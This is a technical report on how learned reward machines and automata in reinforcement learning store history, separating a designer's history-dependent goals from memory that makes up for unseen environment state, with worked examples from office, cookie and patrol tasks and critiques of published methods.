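# Telling a designer's history-dependent goal from memory that makes up for unseen environment state in learned automata

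## Why might a learned automaton need to remember the past?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards, which are numbers that score the results. In the simplest problems, the reward depends only on the present situation and the action. In many others, it also depends on what happened earlier. Researchers often describe such a reward with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events occur. Its current state is a short summary of the past. A person can write the automaton by hand, or an algorithm can learn it from the agent's recorded experience.

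A learned automaton can carry memory because the task's designer cares about what happened earlier, or because the agent's sensors miss some fact about the world that earlier events reveal. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) give both among their reasons for learning history-dependent rewards, noting that people describe many tasks as a series of subtasks and that the agent's description of its situation may lack relevant features. Which reason applies makes little difference to an agent that only has to collect reward, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to infer a person's goals from the automaton.

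### States, observations and traces

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent chooses an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* and gives the agent a reward *r*. The probability of each outcome, *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*), depends only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook, Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, not on the process, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A description of the present is Markov if it meets this requirement, so that also knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. The position of a thrown ball is not Markov, because predicting where the ball will go also requires knowing which way it is moving.

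An agent rarely senses the whole environment state, which is everything about the world that affects what happens next. The partially observable Markov decision process therefore adds a set of observations, which are what the agent senses at one moment, and a rule *ω*(*o* | *s*) for how likely each observation *o* is in each state *s*. Under partial observability, different environment states can give the same observation. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms and a hallway, where pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of the other two. The agent sees only the room it is in, so from the hallway it cannot see which room has the cookie. Rewards and transitions are Markov relative to the environment state by definition, but they need not be Markov relative to the observations, so the agent may have to take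 its whole history into account.

A trace records such an interaction as a repeating sequence of observation, action and reward, though some traces lack the rewards. The behaviour policy is the action-selection rule that produced the trace. Much of the literature uses "state" for whatever description the agent receives, even where that description plainly leaves something out.

### Labels and reward machines

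An automaton that had to read raw observations would be unwieldy, so most methods first translate each step into a label, a named event such as "button pressed" or "at the office". A labelling function does the translation. A reward machine, in the definition of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, then has these parts:

- a finite set of machine states, *U*
- a start state, *u*₀
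- a transition function, which takes the present machine state and the present label and returns the next machine state
- a reward function, which in the simple version takes the same two inputs and returns a number

Some machines also have terminal states, which end the episode. In the general version, each machine state returns a reward function over environment states and actions instead of a single number.

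One machine state is enough for any reward that is already Markov. Extra states let the machine give different rewards for the same step after different pasts, but only if a finite summary is enough to distinguish those pasts. The machine could not, for example, represent a reward that depended on an unlimited count of visits to a room.

### Coffee and patrol

The usual test bed is a simulated office laid out as a grid, with a coffee machine, a mail room, an office, fragile decorations and four marked locations, A to D. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through one run of the coffee task, in which the agent must go to the coffee machine and then to the office. The agent observes only its position on a 12 by 9 grid.

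| Step | Action | New position | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (4, 6) | none | *u*₀ | |
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | coffee | *u*₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4, 6) | none | *u*₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4, 5) | none | *u*₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4, 4) | office | accepting | 1 |

If the agent had skipped the detour and gone straight down from its starting square, it would have made the same last move between the same two squares, but the reward would have been 0. Position and action therefore determine the reward only in combination with the machine state.

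Formally, *u*₁ records that the agent has been to the coffee machine. But Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues describe the agent as picking up coffee there and delivering it, and on that description *u*₁ stands in for a physical fact that the observation omits, namely that the robot is carrying coffee. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) interprets its learned automaton the same way. Its version of the office has two coffee machines, and bringing strong coffee to the office earns a reward of 2, while weak coffee earns 1. The paper describes the automaton's states as holding the strong coffee and holding the weak coffee.

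In the patrol task, the robot must visit A, B, C and D in order. A machine for this task needs four states, one for each location the robot may have to visit next, and can give the reward when the robot reaches D. Visiting A need not change anything physical about the robot or the building, so a robot at B that has already visited A may be in the same physical situation as one that went directly to B. The two differ in their progress through the task, and the machine needs memory to track that progress.

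The automata do not show this difference. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, draw the automata for the coffee and patrol tasks side by side and learned versions with two and four states from observed rewards, but the number of states only reflects the number of stops. If the coffee machine is renamed "A" and the office "B", the coffee task becomes a patrol with two stops. Strictly, the version of the office that Parac and colleagues define contains only positions and labels, and the coffee is part of how people describe the grid.

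### Holding the full state fixed

A criterion that separates the two cases has to refer to both the world and the designer. The one used throughout this report compares how the designer values doing an action *a* in a full environment state *s* after two different pasts that could both have led to *s*. If the valuations differ for at least one choice of *s*, *a* and the two pasts, the designer has history-dependent intent, and the memory that tracks the difference is part of the goal. If they never differ, any memory in the machine is compensating memory, which an agent that could see the full environment state would not need.

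In the coffee task, the full state includes the contents of the robot's tray. Given those contents, someone who wants coffee has no reason to care which squares the robot crossed. In the patrol task, even if the robot's position, its battery charge and every object in the building are held fixed, how much the designer values reaching D still depends on whether the robot has been to A, B and C.

Whether a task has an order is a poor guide to why a learned automaton needs memory. In Rens and Raskin's running example, an agent finds a treasure map, hires a guide, reaches the treasure and sells it to a jeweller, earning successive rewards of 10, 25, 90 and 35. Although these steps come in order, as in a patrol, each of the first three leaves the agent with something new, and an agent that could observe its possessions would probably need little or no memory to predict the rewards. Rens and Raskin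 also mention the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, which requires a fixed sequence of operations, and legal procedures, which require documents in a particular order. The shutdown sequence presumably matters because of what each operation does to the reactor. Someone who could see the plant's whole state would then judge the next operation by that state, whereas a court may care about the order of filing itself.

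The same automaton's memory can express a history-dependent goal for one designer and make up for unseen state for another. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for serving food only if the diner's hands were washed earlier and nothing has dirtied them since. A designer who cares about hygiene wants clean hands, so the memory makes up for a missing dirt sensor. But a designer who wants the agent to respect a rite of washing before meals may care about the washing itself, even if the hands were already clean.

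### Two difficulties with the criterion

The comparison holds the full state fixed, but the traces record only part of that state. A trace of the coffee task lists positions, moves and rewards, but not the contents of the tray. We therefore cannot use the traces to identify two moments with the same full state and check whether the reward differed.

The other difficulty is the word "full", because any record of the past can be relabelled as part of the state. Gaon and Brafman note that, except in pathological cases, one can always add variables to the state, such as "coffee ordered and not yet served", until the reward becomes Markov. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) had already automated this with an algorithm that labels each original state (the "base state") with a logical formula that summarises the relevant history. In one example, two facts, P and Q, give four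 base states, and the agent earns a reward whenever Q holds now and P held two steps ago. If every state can follow every other, the expanded process has 12 states and its reward is Markov, but the world has not changed. If those 12 states counted as the full environment state, no valuation could vary with the past once the state was fixed, and every memory, including the patrol's, would be classed as compensating.

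Physical detail can cause the same trouble. A robot that has been to A has a slightly emptier battery, and perhaps an extra line in its log file. If states are described in enough detail, two different pasts may never end in the same state, and then the criterion can't be applied because there are no pasts to compare.

So the criterion needs an independent account of which variables belong to the world. One reasonable test is to imagine the fact without its usual history. If a colleague puts a full cup on the robot's tray by hand, the person waiting for coffee should be just as satisfied as if the robot had fetched it, but if a colleague forges an entry in the patrol log, the person who ordered the patrol should not be satisfied. Cups, dirt and battery charge therefore count as environment state, while a tally kept only to compute the reward does not, and neither does a log entry that matters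 to the designer only as evidence of a visit. Some cases remain unclear, such as the proposal by Bacchus and colleagues to reward coffee delivery only after a request. The requester's continuing thirst is a fact about the world, but the designer's wish to honour requests whether or not the requester is still thirsty is history-dependent intent. Many real designers probably care about both.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, train neural networks to predict the score that an evaluator would give to a whole run, using a hidden state that builds up along the way. They say the hidden state could be a feature of the environment that only the evaluator can detect, or something in the evaluator's mind, and call the choice between these interpretations "a matter of taste" because the mathematical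 problem is the same. That seems right for fitting a model of the scores, but it is less helpful for finding out what the evaluator values, because the two interpretations then give different answers.

Early and colleagues do impose one condition, which is that events in the environment may change the hidden state but the hidden state may never affect later events. A patrol tally meets this condition. So does the key in one of their tasks, which the agent must collect before a treasure zone gives any reward, and which does not affect where the agent can go. The condition cannot replace the criterion, because a physical object also meets it whenever the object affects only the reward, and the traces may then fit both readings equally well.

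### Reward memory is not yet intent

Reward memory consists of the facts about the past needed to predict the reward from the present observation and action. Transition memory consists of the facts about the past needed to predict the next observation from the present observation and action. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) similarly distinguishes processes with non-Markov rewards, non-Markov transitions, or both. Earlier automata dealt only with the reward, so Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the transition machine, an automaton whose state helps predict the next observation.

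Both kinds of memory are properties of data and can be defined without mentioning a designer, whereas history-dependent intent is a property of a person's wishes. If a scale were fitted under the robot's tray, the reward memory in the coffee task would disappear, although nobody's wishes would have changed. The reward memory in the patrol task would also disappear if a screen in the corridor displayed the next stop, but the designer would care about the order as much as before.

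Designers can also program rewards that misstate what they want. Sutton and Barto advise them to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how. A building manager who wants the rooms free of intruders, but cannot see into them, may well reward a robot for patrolling them in a fixed order. The data then contain reward memory for A, B and C. But if the manager knew the full state of the building, and every room was empty, they might not care whether the robot had been to A.

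When rewards come from human ratings, an automaton may need memory because of how people rate experiences. Early and colleagues cite psychological findings that people who score an experience afterwards give extra weight to its peak and end rather than simply adding up its moments. In their example, an agent plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings. Predicting those ratings requires remembering the best day, even if each day's enjoyment depended on that day alone. Early and colleagues leave it to others to decide whether such an agent should plan for the biased rating or for a holiday that is good throughout.

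## What does an automaton store when it is learned to make a partially observable problem Markov?

Some researchers learn an automaton to serve as an agent's memory, without asking what it reveals about the designer. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach. The method searches for a reward machine whose state, combined with the current observation, makes the problem Markov, so the agent can act well without the rest of its history. Toro Icarte and colleagues extended the work in 2021 with fuller proofs and better search methods.

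Although they call the result a reward machine, their search chooses the machine's states to help predict the next label, without using the rewards. The designer's goal can influence the states mainly through which labels a person supplies.

### Three machines for one reward

Their running example is the cookie domain, which has a hallway and three rooms, with a button in the orange room. There is no cookie at the start. Pressing the button makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and pressing it again before the cookie is eaten replaces that cookie with a new one, again in the green or the blue room at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a cookie, which it then eats. A label records the colour of the agent's current room, whether a cookie is there, whether the agent has just pressed the button, and whether it has just eaten a cookie.

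Toro Icarte and colleagues draw three machines for this task. All three give a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, but they store different amounts of information.

The smallest automaton has one state. It can give the right reward because the label already indicates that the agent has eaten a cookie. It is useless as a memory because an agent in the hallway could not use it to decide whether to press the button or look for a cookie.

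A machine with three states is enough for optimal behaviour. In the first state the agent should press the button, and in the second it should try the blue room. If that room is empty, the machine moves to the third state, in which the agent should go to the green room. This works for an agent that always tries the blue room first. If the agent tried the green room first and found it empty, the machine would have no state to record that the cookie must be in the blue room.

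The largest machine has four states:

- *u*₀: there is no cookie
- *u*₁: there is a cookie in either the green or the blue room
- *u*₂: the cookie is in the green room
- *u*₃: the cookie is in the blue room

Pressing the button moves the machine from *u*₀ to *u*₁. When the agent next enters the green or the blue room, it either sees the cookie or can infer that the cookie is in the other room, and the machine moves to *u*₂ or *u*₃. Eating the cookie returns the machine to *u*₀.

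All of this is compensating memory, because the cookie's location is part of the full environment state, and someone who wants cookies eaten has no reason to value eating one differently because of how the agent found it. It is also all transition memory, because the present observation and action do not predict what the agent will see on entering a room. They do predict the reward, since the agent can see a cookie before stepping onto it.

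Rens and Raskin nevertheless treated the four-state machine as a reward model. They added an explicit eating action that leaves crumbs, supplied the machine as the true history-dependent reward, and tested whether their algorithm could learn it. The algorithm recovered the machine in all ten trials, in about a second each, but the machine mostly recorded where the cookie was.

### Perfect machines

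Each of the three machines fits a different criterion for choosing among candidates. A search for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards would return the single-state machine. A search for the machine whose best policy (rule for choosing actions) earns the most reward could return the three-state machine, but this requires computing the best policy for every candidate, which Toro Icarte and colleagues consider too much computation. They instead look for a machine whose state holds everything from the past that helps with prediction.

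They call a machine perfect, for a given environment and labelling function, if this equation holds for every trace that any policy could produce:

Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *o*₀, *a*₀, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the state the machine reaches from *u*₀ after reading the labels up to time *t*. The left side is the probability of the next observation and the reward given the whole history. The right side conditions only on the present observation, machine state and action. If the two sides are always equal, the rest of the history adds no information about the next observation and the reward.

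The three-state machine fails this test. Suppose the agent presses the button, finds the green room empty and walks to the blue room. Given the whole history, it is certain to see a cookie there. But the machine is still in the state it entered when the agent pressed the button. It would be in the same state if the agent had gone straight to the blue room, with only an even chance of seeing a cookie.

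The equation covers observations and rewards together, so it doesn't distinguish between the two sources of memory. A perfect machine for the patrol task has to record which stops the robot has made, because the reward at D depends on them, and one for the cookie domain has to record where the cookie is. We therefore can't tell whether a machine's memory expresses a designer's intent just from knowing that the machine is perfect. A perfect machine can also have states that aren't useful. If we made two copies of the four-state machine and switched between them each time the agent ate a cookie, the resulting eight-state machine would still be perfect, even though it would also record whether the number of cookies eaten was odd or even.

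### When a perfect machine exists, and what it guarantees

Two theorems connect perfect machines to belief states. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible environment states, given everything the agent has done and observed. When the agent takes action *a* and observes *o′*, its belief *b* changes to

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *ω*(*o′* | *s′*) Σₛ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum updates the old belief according to the environment's dynamics, and *ω* then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. Just after a button press, the green and blue rooms each have a probability of ½ in the belief. If the agent then finds the blue room empty, the probabilities become 1 for green and 0 for blue.

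By Theorem 4, a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The proof builds a machine with one state for each belief, and each label changes the machine's state in the same way it updates the belief. The cookie domain meets the condition because a single look into a room is enough to tell where the cookie is. If the agent instead had an unreliable sense of smell, each sniff could shift the probabilities slightly. The number of reachable beliefs could then be infinite, in which case the theorem would not guarantee a perfect machine.

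The proof also assumes labels that identify every pair of action and observation, so the 2019 version of the theorem guarantees only that a perfect machine exists for some labelling function. If a person chooses a shorter list of labels, there may be no perfect machine.

By Theorem 5, if a machine is perfect, any policy that is optimal among those using only its state and the present observation is also optimal for the original problem. The proof relies on the fact that the agent's future depends on its past only through predictions of observations and rewards, which a perfect machine preserves. Optimal here means optimal for the environment's rewards, not for any reward numbers written in the machine. The converse is false, since the three-state machine supports an optimal policy without being perfect.

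### Scoring a machine by what can happen next

Checking the equation directly would require a model that predicts full observations, which might be camera images. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a less demanding test based on labels. A perfect machine should at least distinguish what can happen next from what can't. For example, when the machine is in *u*₃, the agent should never find a cookie in the green room.

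For each machine state *u* and label *σ*, let *N*(*u*, *σ*) be the set of labels that ever come next in the traces. The search then looks for a machine, with no more than a chosen number of states, that minimises

Σ log |*N*(*x*ₜ, *σ*ₜ)|

over all steps of all traces. The bars denote the number of labels in the set. If a machine's predictions treated every label in the set as equally likely, the one that actually came next would have probability 1/|*N*|, and the logarithm is the usual penalty for such a prediction. A step with only one possible successor costs nothing.

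Two short traces are enough to see how this works. In one, the agent's labels are hallway, orange room, orange room with button pressed, orange room, hallway, empty blue room, hallway, and green room with cookie. The other has the same first five labels, followed by empty green room, hallway, and blue room with cookie. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Machine | Steps with more than one possible next label | Total |
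|---|---|---|
| One state | 6 × ln 5 + 4 × ln 2 | 12.43 |
| Three states | 3 × ln 3 | 3.30 |
| Four states | 2 × ln 2 | 1.39 |

In the one-state machine, the hallway label is followed by another label six times, and five of those labels are different. The orange-room label appears four times, followed by either a button press or the hallway. In the four-state machine, the only uncertainty is whether the agent will try the blue or the green room after pressing the button. Longer traces would enlarge several of these sets of following labels, but the machines would stay in the same order.

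Before searching for a machine, Toro Icarte and colleagues usually compress the traces by deleting consecutive repeats of a label. In the cookie domain, this reduces a million steps to about 49,000. A machine learned from compressed traces cannot count how long the agent stayed in the hallway, so it could not represent a designer's goal that the agent wait somewhere for three steps.

The objective limits the number of states but does not penalize using them. With only 1,000 steps from the cookie domain, an exact solver achieved an average score of 12.6 with a limit of five states and 6.5 with a limit of ten, even though four states are enough for a perfect machine. The extra states were probably fitting chance patterns in the small sample. With a million steps, the best search method scored 26,462.6 with a limit of five and 26,461.7 with a limit of ten, so the additional states made almost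 no difference.

### The rewards come afterwards

The search objective doesn't include rewards, so any choice of reward function for the machine gives the same score. After the search fixes the states and transitions, Toro Icarte and colleagues set the reward for each pair of machine state and label to the average reward recorded there. Some learning algorithms need these averages, while others can use the environment's rewards directly.

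This does no harm in the cookie domain, because the "cookie eaten" label determines the reward. The patrol task would be more difficult. In the office, the labels that can come next do not depend on whether the robot has visited A, B and C in order, so keeping track of the patrol does not improve the search's predictions. If a fifth of the robot's arrivals at D completed a round, a machine without this memory, which expresses the designer's intent, would assign D a reward of 0.2, although the robot only ever received 0 or 1. A label marking each completed round would make tracking the order useful for prediction, but whoever wrote the labelling function would already have had to track it.

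The search can also produce memory that looks like it tracks a patrol when the designer's goal involves none. In a corridor of five squares labelled A, blank, B, blank and C, suppose the agent can see which square it is on and earns a reward whenever it steps onto C. The present observation and action already predict everything, so a one-state machine is perfect. But A, B and C can all follow a blank label, so each blank adds ln 3, or 1.10, to that machine's loss. A three-state machine that records the last letter visited has a lower loss, because only A or B can come next if the last letter was A, which reduces the amount added to ln 2, or 0.69. The search would therefore select a machine that records visits to A, B and C, though the designer's goal doesn't depend on past visits and the agent doesn't need the memory.

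This is also a counterexample to Theorem 6 in the extended paper. The theorem states that, with unlimited traces from a policy that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit minimises the objective. This is true if each label identifies the observation, but it can fail when the labels leave out something the agent sees. In the published reviews of the original paper from NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, one reviewer could not follow the theorem's proof. The reviewer suspected a discrepancy between the definition of a perfect machine and the objective, and the corridor suggests this was right.

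So a state in a machine learned this way may record environment state that the agent's sensors miss. It may also make up for coarse labels or fit noise in a small sample, and neither of these is due to the sensors.

### A force the agent cannot see

Toro Icarte and colleagues give their own example in which the objective can miss memory the agent needs. The agent again earns a reward for eating a cookie, but an unseen force pulls it down, so trying to move up usually moves it down. Pressing a button turns the force off, and pressing it again turns the force back on. The best plan is to press the button and then go to the cookie.

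The only labels are "button pressed" and "cookie eaten". A perfect machine has two states, one for force on and one for force off, and each button press switches it to the other state. Both states give a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and 0 otherwise. They differ only in the effects of the agent's actions, so the machine contains transition memory and no reward memory.

If the force were already off, the designer would presumably be happy for the agent to ignore the button. But someone who saw only the agent's behaviour, or a drawing of the machine, might think the task requires two stops, like fetching coffee and taking it to the office.

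The search can miss this machine because the force changes the probabilities of events without making any of them impossible. An agent moving against the force can still occasionally reach the cookie. A step with no event can therefore be followed by no event, a button press or a cookie, whether the force is on or off. Since these three labels are possible in both states, each such step adds ln 3 to the search objective with either one machine state or two. If the force made the cookie unreachable, "cookie eaten" would drop out of one state's set of possible labels, and separating the states would lower the objective.

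A NeurIPS reviewer asked when predicting possible labels would be a poor substitute for predicting observations, and the unseen force is a clear example. A score based on how often each outcome occurs at each position would detect the difference, but it would require fitting the predictive model that Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### How well the learned memory worked

The experiments used three small grid worlds with the same layout of three rooms and a hallway. Actions failed 5% of the time, and the agent could see only the room it was in.

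| Domain | Reward | What the agent has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 1 for each cookie eaten | where the cookie is |
| Symbol | 1 for going to the correct symbol, −1 for a wrong one | the symbol, and sometimes an arrow, shown in the orange room |
| 2-keys | 1 for reaching coffee behind two locked doors | where the two keys are |

Only the symbol domain needs memory to predict the reward itself, because the agent can't see the instruction in the orange room when it reaches a symbol elsewhere. Memory of the instruction is also compensating memory, because the instruction is a fact about the world. The search can find this memory without using rewards, presumably because an agent that returns to the orange room sees the same instruction again.

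In each run, the agent first acted at random for 200,000 steps, and the program used these traces to find a machine with up to ten states. The agent then learned a policy that took the observation and the machine state as input. If a label appeared that the machine's sets did not allow, the program added the new trace to its data and searched again. If the new machine scored better, it replaced the old one, and the agent learned its policy again from scratch.

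The extended paper compares four search methods on 120 sets of traces and size limits. Local search starts from a random machine, repeatedly makes the best single change to a transition, and restarts when no change helps. Counting ties, it found the best score in 85 cases, while constraint programming, an exact method, did so in 60 and was strongest on small data sets. Local search ran a million steps in less than two and a half minutes on 62 processor cores.

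Toro Icarte and colleagues ran their method 30 times in each domain. It reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, a version that learned a separate network for each machine state did considerably better than one that used a single network.

They compared these results with A3C, ACER and PPO, standard learning algorithms at the time, each using a recurrent neural network called an LSTM as its memory. A fourth baseline, DDQN, received the last ten observations. All four did better than random behaviour, but none made much progress. The comparison favoured the baselines in one respect, because the graphs show the new method's median run against each baseline's best performance. In a shorter 2019 paper, *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues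 reported that the baselines made little progress even after five million steps.

One NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments weak and thought they should have included a method that learns a model of the environment, since the new method does something similar. The criticism is fair, because the three domains share a floor plan and suit an automaton with a few states. The experiments still show that the learned machines held useful memory. In the 2019 supplement, most of the learned machines scored at least as well as perfect machines written by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues take this to mean either that the search found a perfect machine or that the traces were incomplete. The corridor example suggests that a machine could also score better than a perfect one by storing things the agent can already see.

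### What later work has changed

The original method assumed that labels were always correct. Parac and colleagues have since learned reward machines from noisy labels by giving less weight to traces whose labels are uncertain. Their method outperformed PPO with a recurrent network. But in their model of the environment, the agent sees the full state, and only the rewards and the end of an episode depend on history. Their work therefore solves the noise problem for a machine that models rewards, but leaves it open for one that must also make up for hidden state.

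Other researchers have used automata for different purposes. Wu and colleagues learn one machine for rewards and another for transitions, and *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) learns reward machines from behaviour.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested five neural memories, including newer ones, with and without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. In one task, the agent had to see a cue and remember it until a distant junction. LSTM networks performed at chance without the bonus, but one type of bonus raised their success rate by 48 percentage points. In another task, the agent had to discover and remember an invisible path. The same bonus raised the success rate of a newer network, GatedDeltaNet, from 17% to 63%, but that of the LSTM only from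 14% to 17%. These tasks differ from those used in 2019, but the results suggest that the LSTM baselines used then may have failed partly because they explored too little, and not only because they could not store the necessary facts.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also use the definition of a perfect machine to describe rewards that don't directly train an agent in what to remember. They call a reward structurally sparse if an automaton can reproduce the expected return (the expected total reward) without storing the history the task requires. The cookie domain seems to fit this description, since the one-state machine gives every reward correctly but stores nothing about where the cookie is.

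## What does an automaton store when it is fitted to observed rewards?

Toro Icarte and colleagues choose an automaton that predicts the next label and fill in the rewards afterwards. Other researchers start from the rewards and look for the smallest automaton that reproduces them. Hyde and Santos's method needs no labels and works directly on recorded states, actions and rewards, so the search also has to identify which events matter.

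### Reward conflicts

Two recorded steps form a reward conflict if they have the same state, action and next state but different rewards. "State" here means whatever the agent observes. Suppose a robot moves along three squares in a row, A, B and C, and senses only which square it is on. Two short traces are enough to produce a conflict:

| Trace | Move | Reward | Machine state before and after |
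|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B to A | 0 | *u*₀ → *u*₁ |
| 1 | A to B | 0 | *u*₁ → *u*₁ |
| 1 | B to C | 1 | *u*₁ → *u*₁ |
| 2 | B to C | 0 | *u*₀ → *u*₀ |

The move from B to C earned 1 in the first trace and 0 in the second, so no reward function that depends only on the observed move fits both. The two-state machine in the last column fits both because it switches to *u*₁ when the robot moves from B to A, and rewards reaching C only in *u*₁. Hyde and Santos call a move that causes such a switch a hidden trigger.

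These traces do not show which move is the trigger, because a machine that switched when the robot moved back from A to B would fit them equally well and be just as small. A run that began at A could distinguish the two machines.

### The integer program

To find the smallest machine, Hyde and Santos write the search as an integer program, a problem in which a solver chooses whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. For each recorded step and each ordered pair of machine states, one variable is 1 if the machine goes from the first state to the second on that step, and 0 otherwise. The example above has four steps and two machine states, which makes 16 of these variables. The constraints are:

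- Each step has exactly one pair of machine states.
- Every trace begins in the start state.
- The machine state after one step is the machine state before the next.
- The same observed move from the same machine state always leads to the same next machine state.
- The same observed move with the same pair of machine states always gives the same reward.

The last constraint rules out reward conflicts. Among the assignments that satisfy all five, the solver picks one with the fewest triggers. Hyde and Santos begin with two machine states and add another whenever no assignment satisfies the constraints. Meanwhile, an agent learns to act using the current machine, and any trace that contradicts the machine is added to the data for the next search.

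To save time, they also forbid the machine from returning to a state it has left. This does not matter for a patrol that ends at D, but a patrol that starts again at A needs new states for every round. Three rounds of four stops would take about twelve states instead of four, and most would reflect the length of the recording rather than the task.

Hyde and Santos prove that adding machine states to the traces leaves their reward totals unchanged, and conclude that the result is a suitable basis for maximising reward. But the proof uses only the first constraint, so it would also hold for a machine with the wrong triggers.

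### Every conflict counts as part of the task

Hyde and Santos assume that transitions are Markov in the observed state and that only the reward may depend on history, so the integer program can explain a conflict only through the reward. If the same action in the same square leads to different places, they model this as chance.

Suppose the robot's owner wants parts from a dispenser at C, and driving onto square A presses a plate that switches the dispenser on. The robot cannot sense the dispenser, so its traces could be exactly the two above. The owner would be just as happy if a colleague had switched the dispenser on by hand, so *u*₁ is compensating memory. In another building, a manager wants the robot to inspect A before C and rewards it for doing so. The traces and the learned machine are the same, but *u*₁ now expresses history-dependent intent. The method describes both as tasks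 in which the robot must visit A and then C.

If the plate at A instead opened a door between B and C, the method would need only one machine state and would store nothing about the plate. A robot that tried to move right from B without visiting A would stay at B. "B to B" and "B to C" are different observed moves, so their rewards cannot conflict. The method stores a hidden fact about the world only if that fact changes the reward for a move that otherwise looks the same. The cookie domain's one-state machine omits the cookie's location for the same reason.

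In an earlier method by Gaon and Brafman, obstacles in the environment can affect the learned automaton in another way. The method uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from queries about whether particular sequences earn the reward. The agent answers each query by trying to carry out the sequence. If it fails after a fixed number of attempts, the implementation records the answer as no. A locked door could therefore make the automaton reject a sequence that the designer would have rewarded.

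### The office experiments

Hyde and Santos tested their method on four tasks in the simulated office, hiding both the true machine and the labels from the agent. They ran each task ten times:

| Task | Average number of states learned | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee to the office | 2 | about 4 |
| Bring mail to the office | 2 | about 8 |
| Bring both, collected in either order | about 3.2 | about 39 |
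| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 4 | about 44 |

The agent learned to act optimally in all four tasks. In three of them, the learned machine is the same size as the true one. The task with both coffee and mail needs four states, for a robot that has collected nothing, only coffee, only mail, or both, but the learned machines averaged 3.2. Hyde and Santos explain that the agent occasionally settled on one order of collection and never needed the state for the other. If every run ended with three or four states, that average means about eight runs in ten ended with three, which is more often than "occasionally" suggests.

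A three-state machine of this kind is enough for the agent, but it misrepresents the designer's goal. It shows coffee, then mail, then the office in a fixed order, as in a patrol, although the designer did not care which came first.

In the coffee task, the automaton almost ended up with no memory of coffee. The shortest route to the office passes the coffee machine, so an agent that always took that route would never see conflicting rewards at the office. Hyde and Santos had to make the agent explore more until it reached the office without coffee and received no reward.

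They also built a task called Breakfastworld, in which the agent cooks, eats and leaves. Cooking gives a reward of -0.1 the first time and -0.3 the second, because the agent gets bored. Eating then gives 2, or only 1 if the agent cooked just once and the meal is underdone. When the agent leaves, it receives a further reward equal to its total so far. The machine state reached by cooking once therefore represents both how cooked the food is and how bored the agent is. The reward for leaving depends on a running total, which need not correspond to anything in the kitchen.

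The intermediate rewards make these states much easier to find. The integer programs took about 4 seconds in total, compared with about 1,100 seconds when the agent received the whole amount only on leaving. But the intermediate rewards do not show which states describe the food and which describe the scoring.

### Could the machine reveal what someone has in mind?

Hyde and Santos argue that their machines are easier to interpret than raw histories because they are small and a reader needs to understand only the events that change a machine's state. They say the machine for the coffee task shows that coffee must be brought to the office, but doesn't describe the route. They also suggest that similar methods could help infer goals from behaviour and give insight into "hidden abstractions made by a decision-maker".

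This works only if the observations include every fact about the world that affects the reward. Otherwise, an abstraction attributed to the decision-maker might represent the state of a switch that the sensors missed. The office experiments could not expose this mistake because Hyde and Santos generated every history-dependent reward from a reward machine, so there was no unseen physical fact to confuse with the task.

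The traces would also have to include the alternatives that the person considers equally good, or the machine may encode a preference for one order that came only from the agent's habits. Someone would have to name the triggers correctly. In a machine learned without labels, the triggers are moves between squares, and a reader who knows what is on the map supplies the label "coffee". With only the first two traces above, the reader could not tell whether the trigger was entering A or leaving it.

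### Learning the environment and the task together

Learning a model of the environment along with the automaton might do better. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2023) does this for tasks that give a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before. Its task automaton reads labels and enters an accepting state when the task is complete. The full state consists of the agent's position and its progress through the task. The agent observes its position and reward but not its progress.

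A hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes with fixed probabilities and produces what the observer sees, suits this arrangement. Abate and colleagues first let the agent move at random and estimate a map of how positions follow one another. They then make one copy of this map for each possible stage of the task and allow a small probability of jumping between copies. The Baum-Welch algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a model's probabilities to make the recorded data more likely, then finds where the jumps occur.

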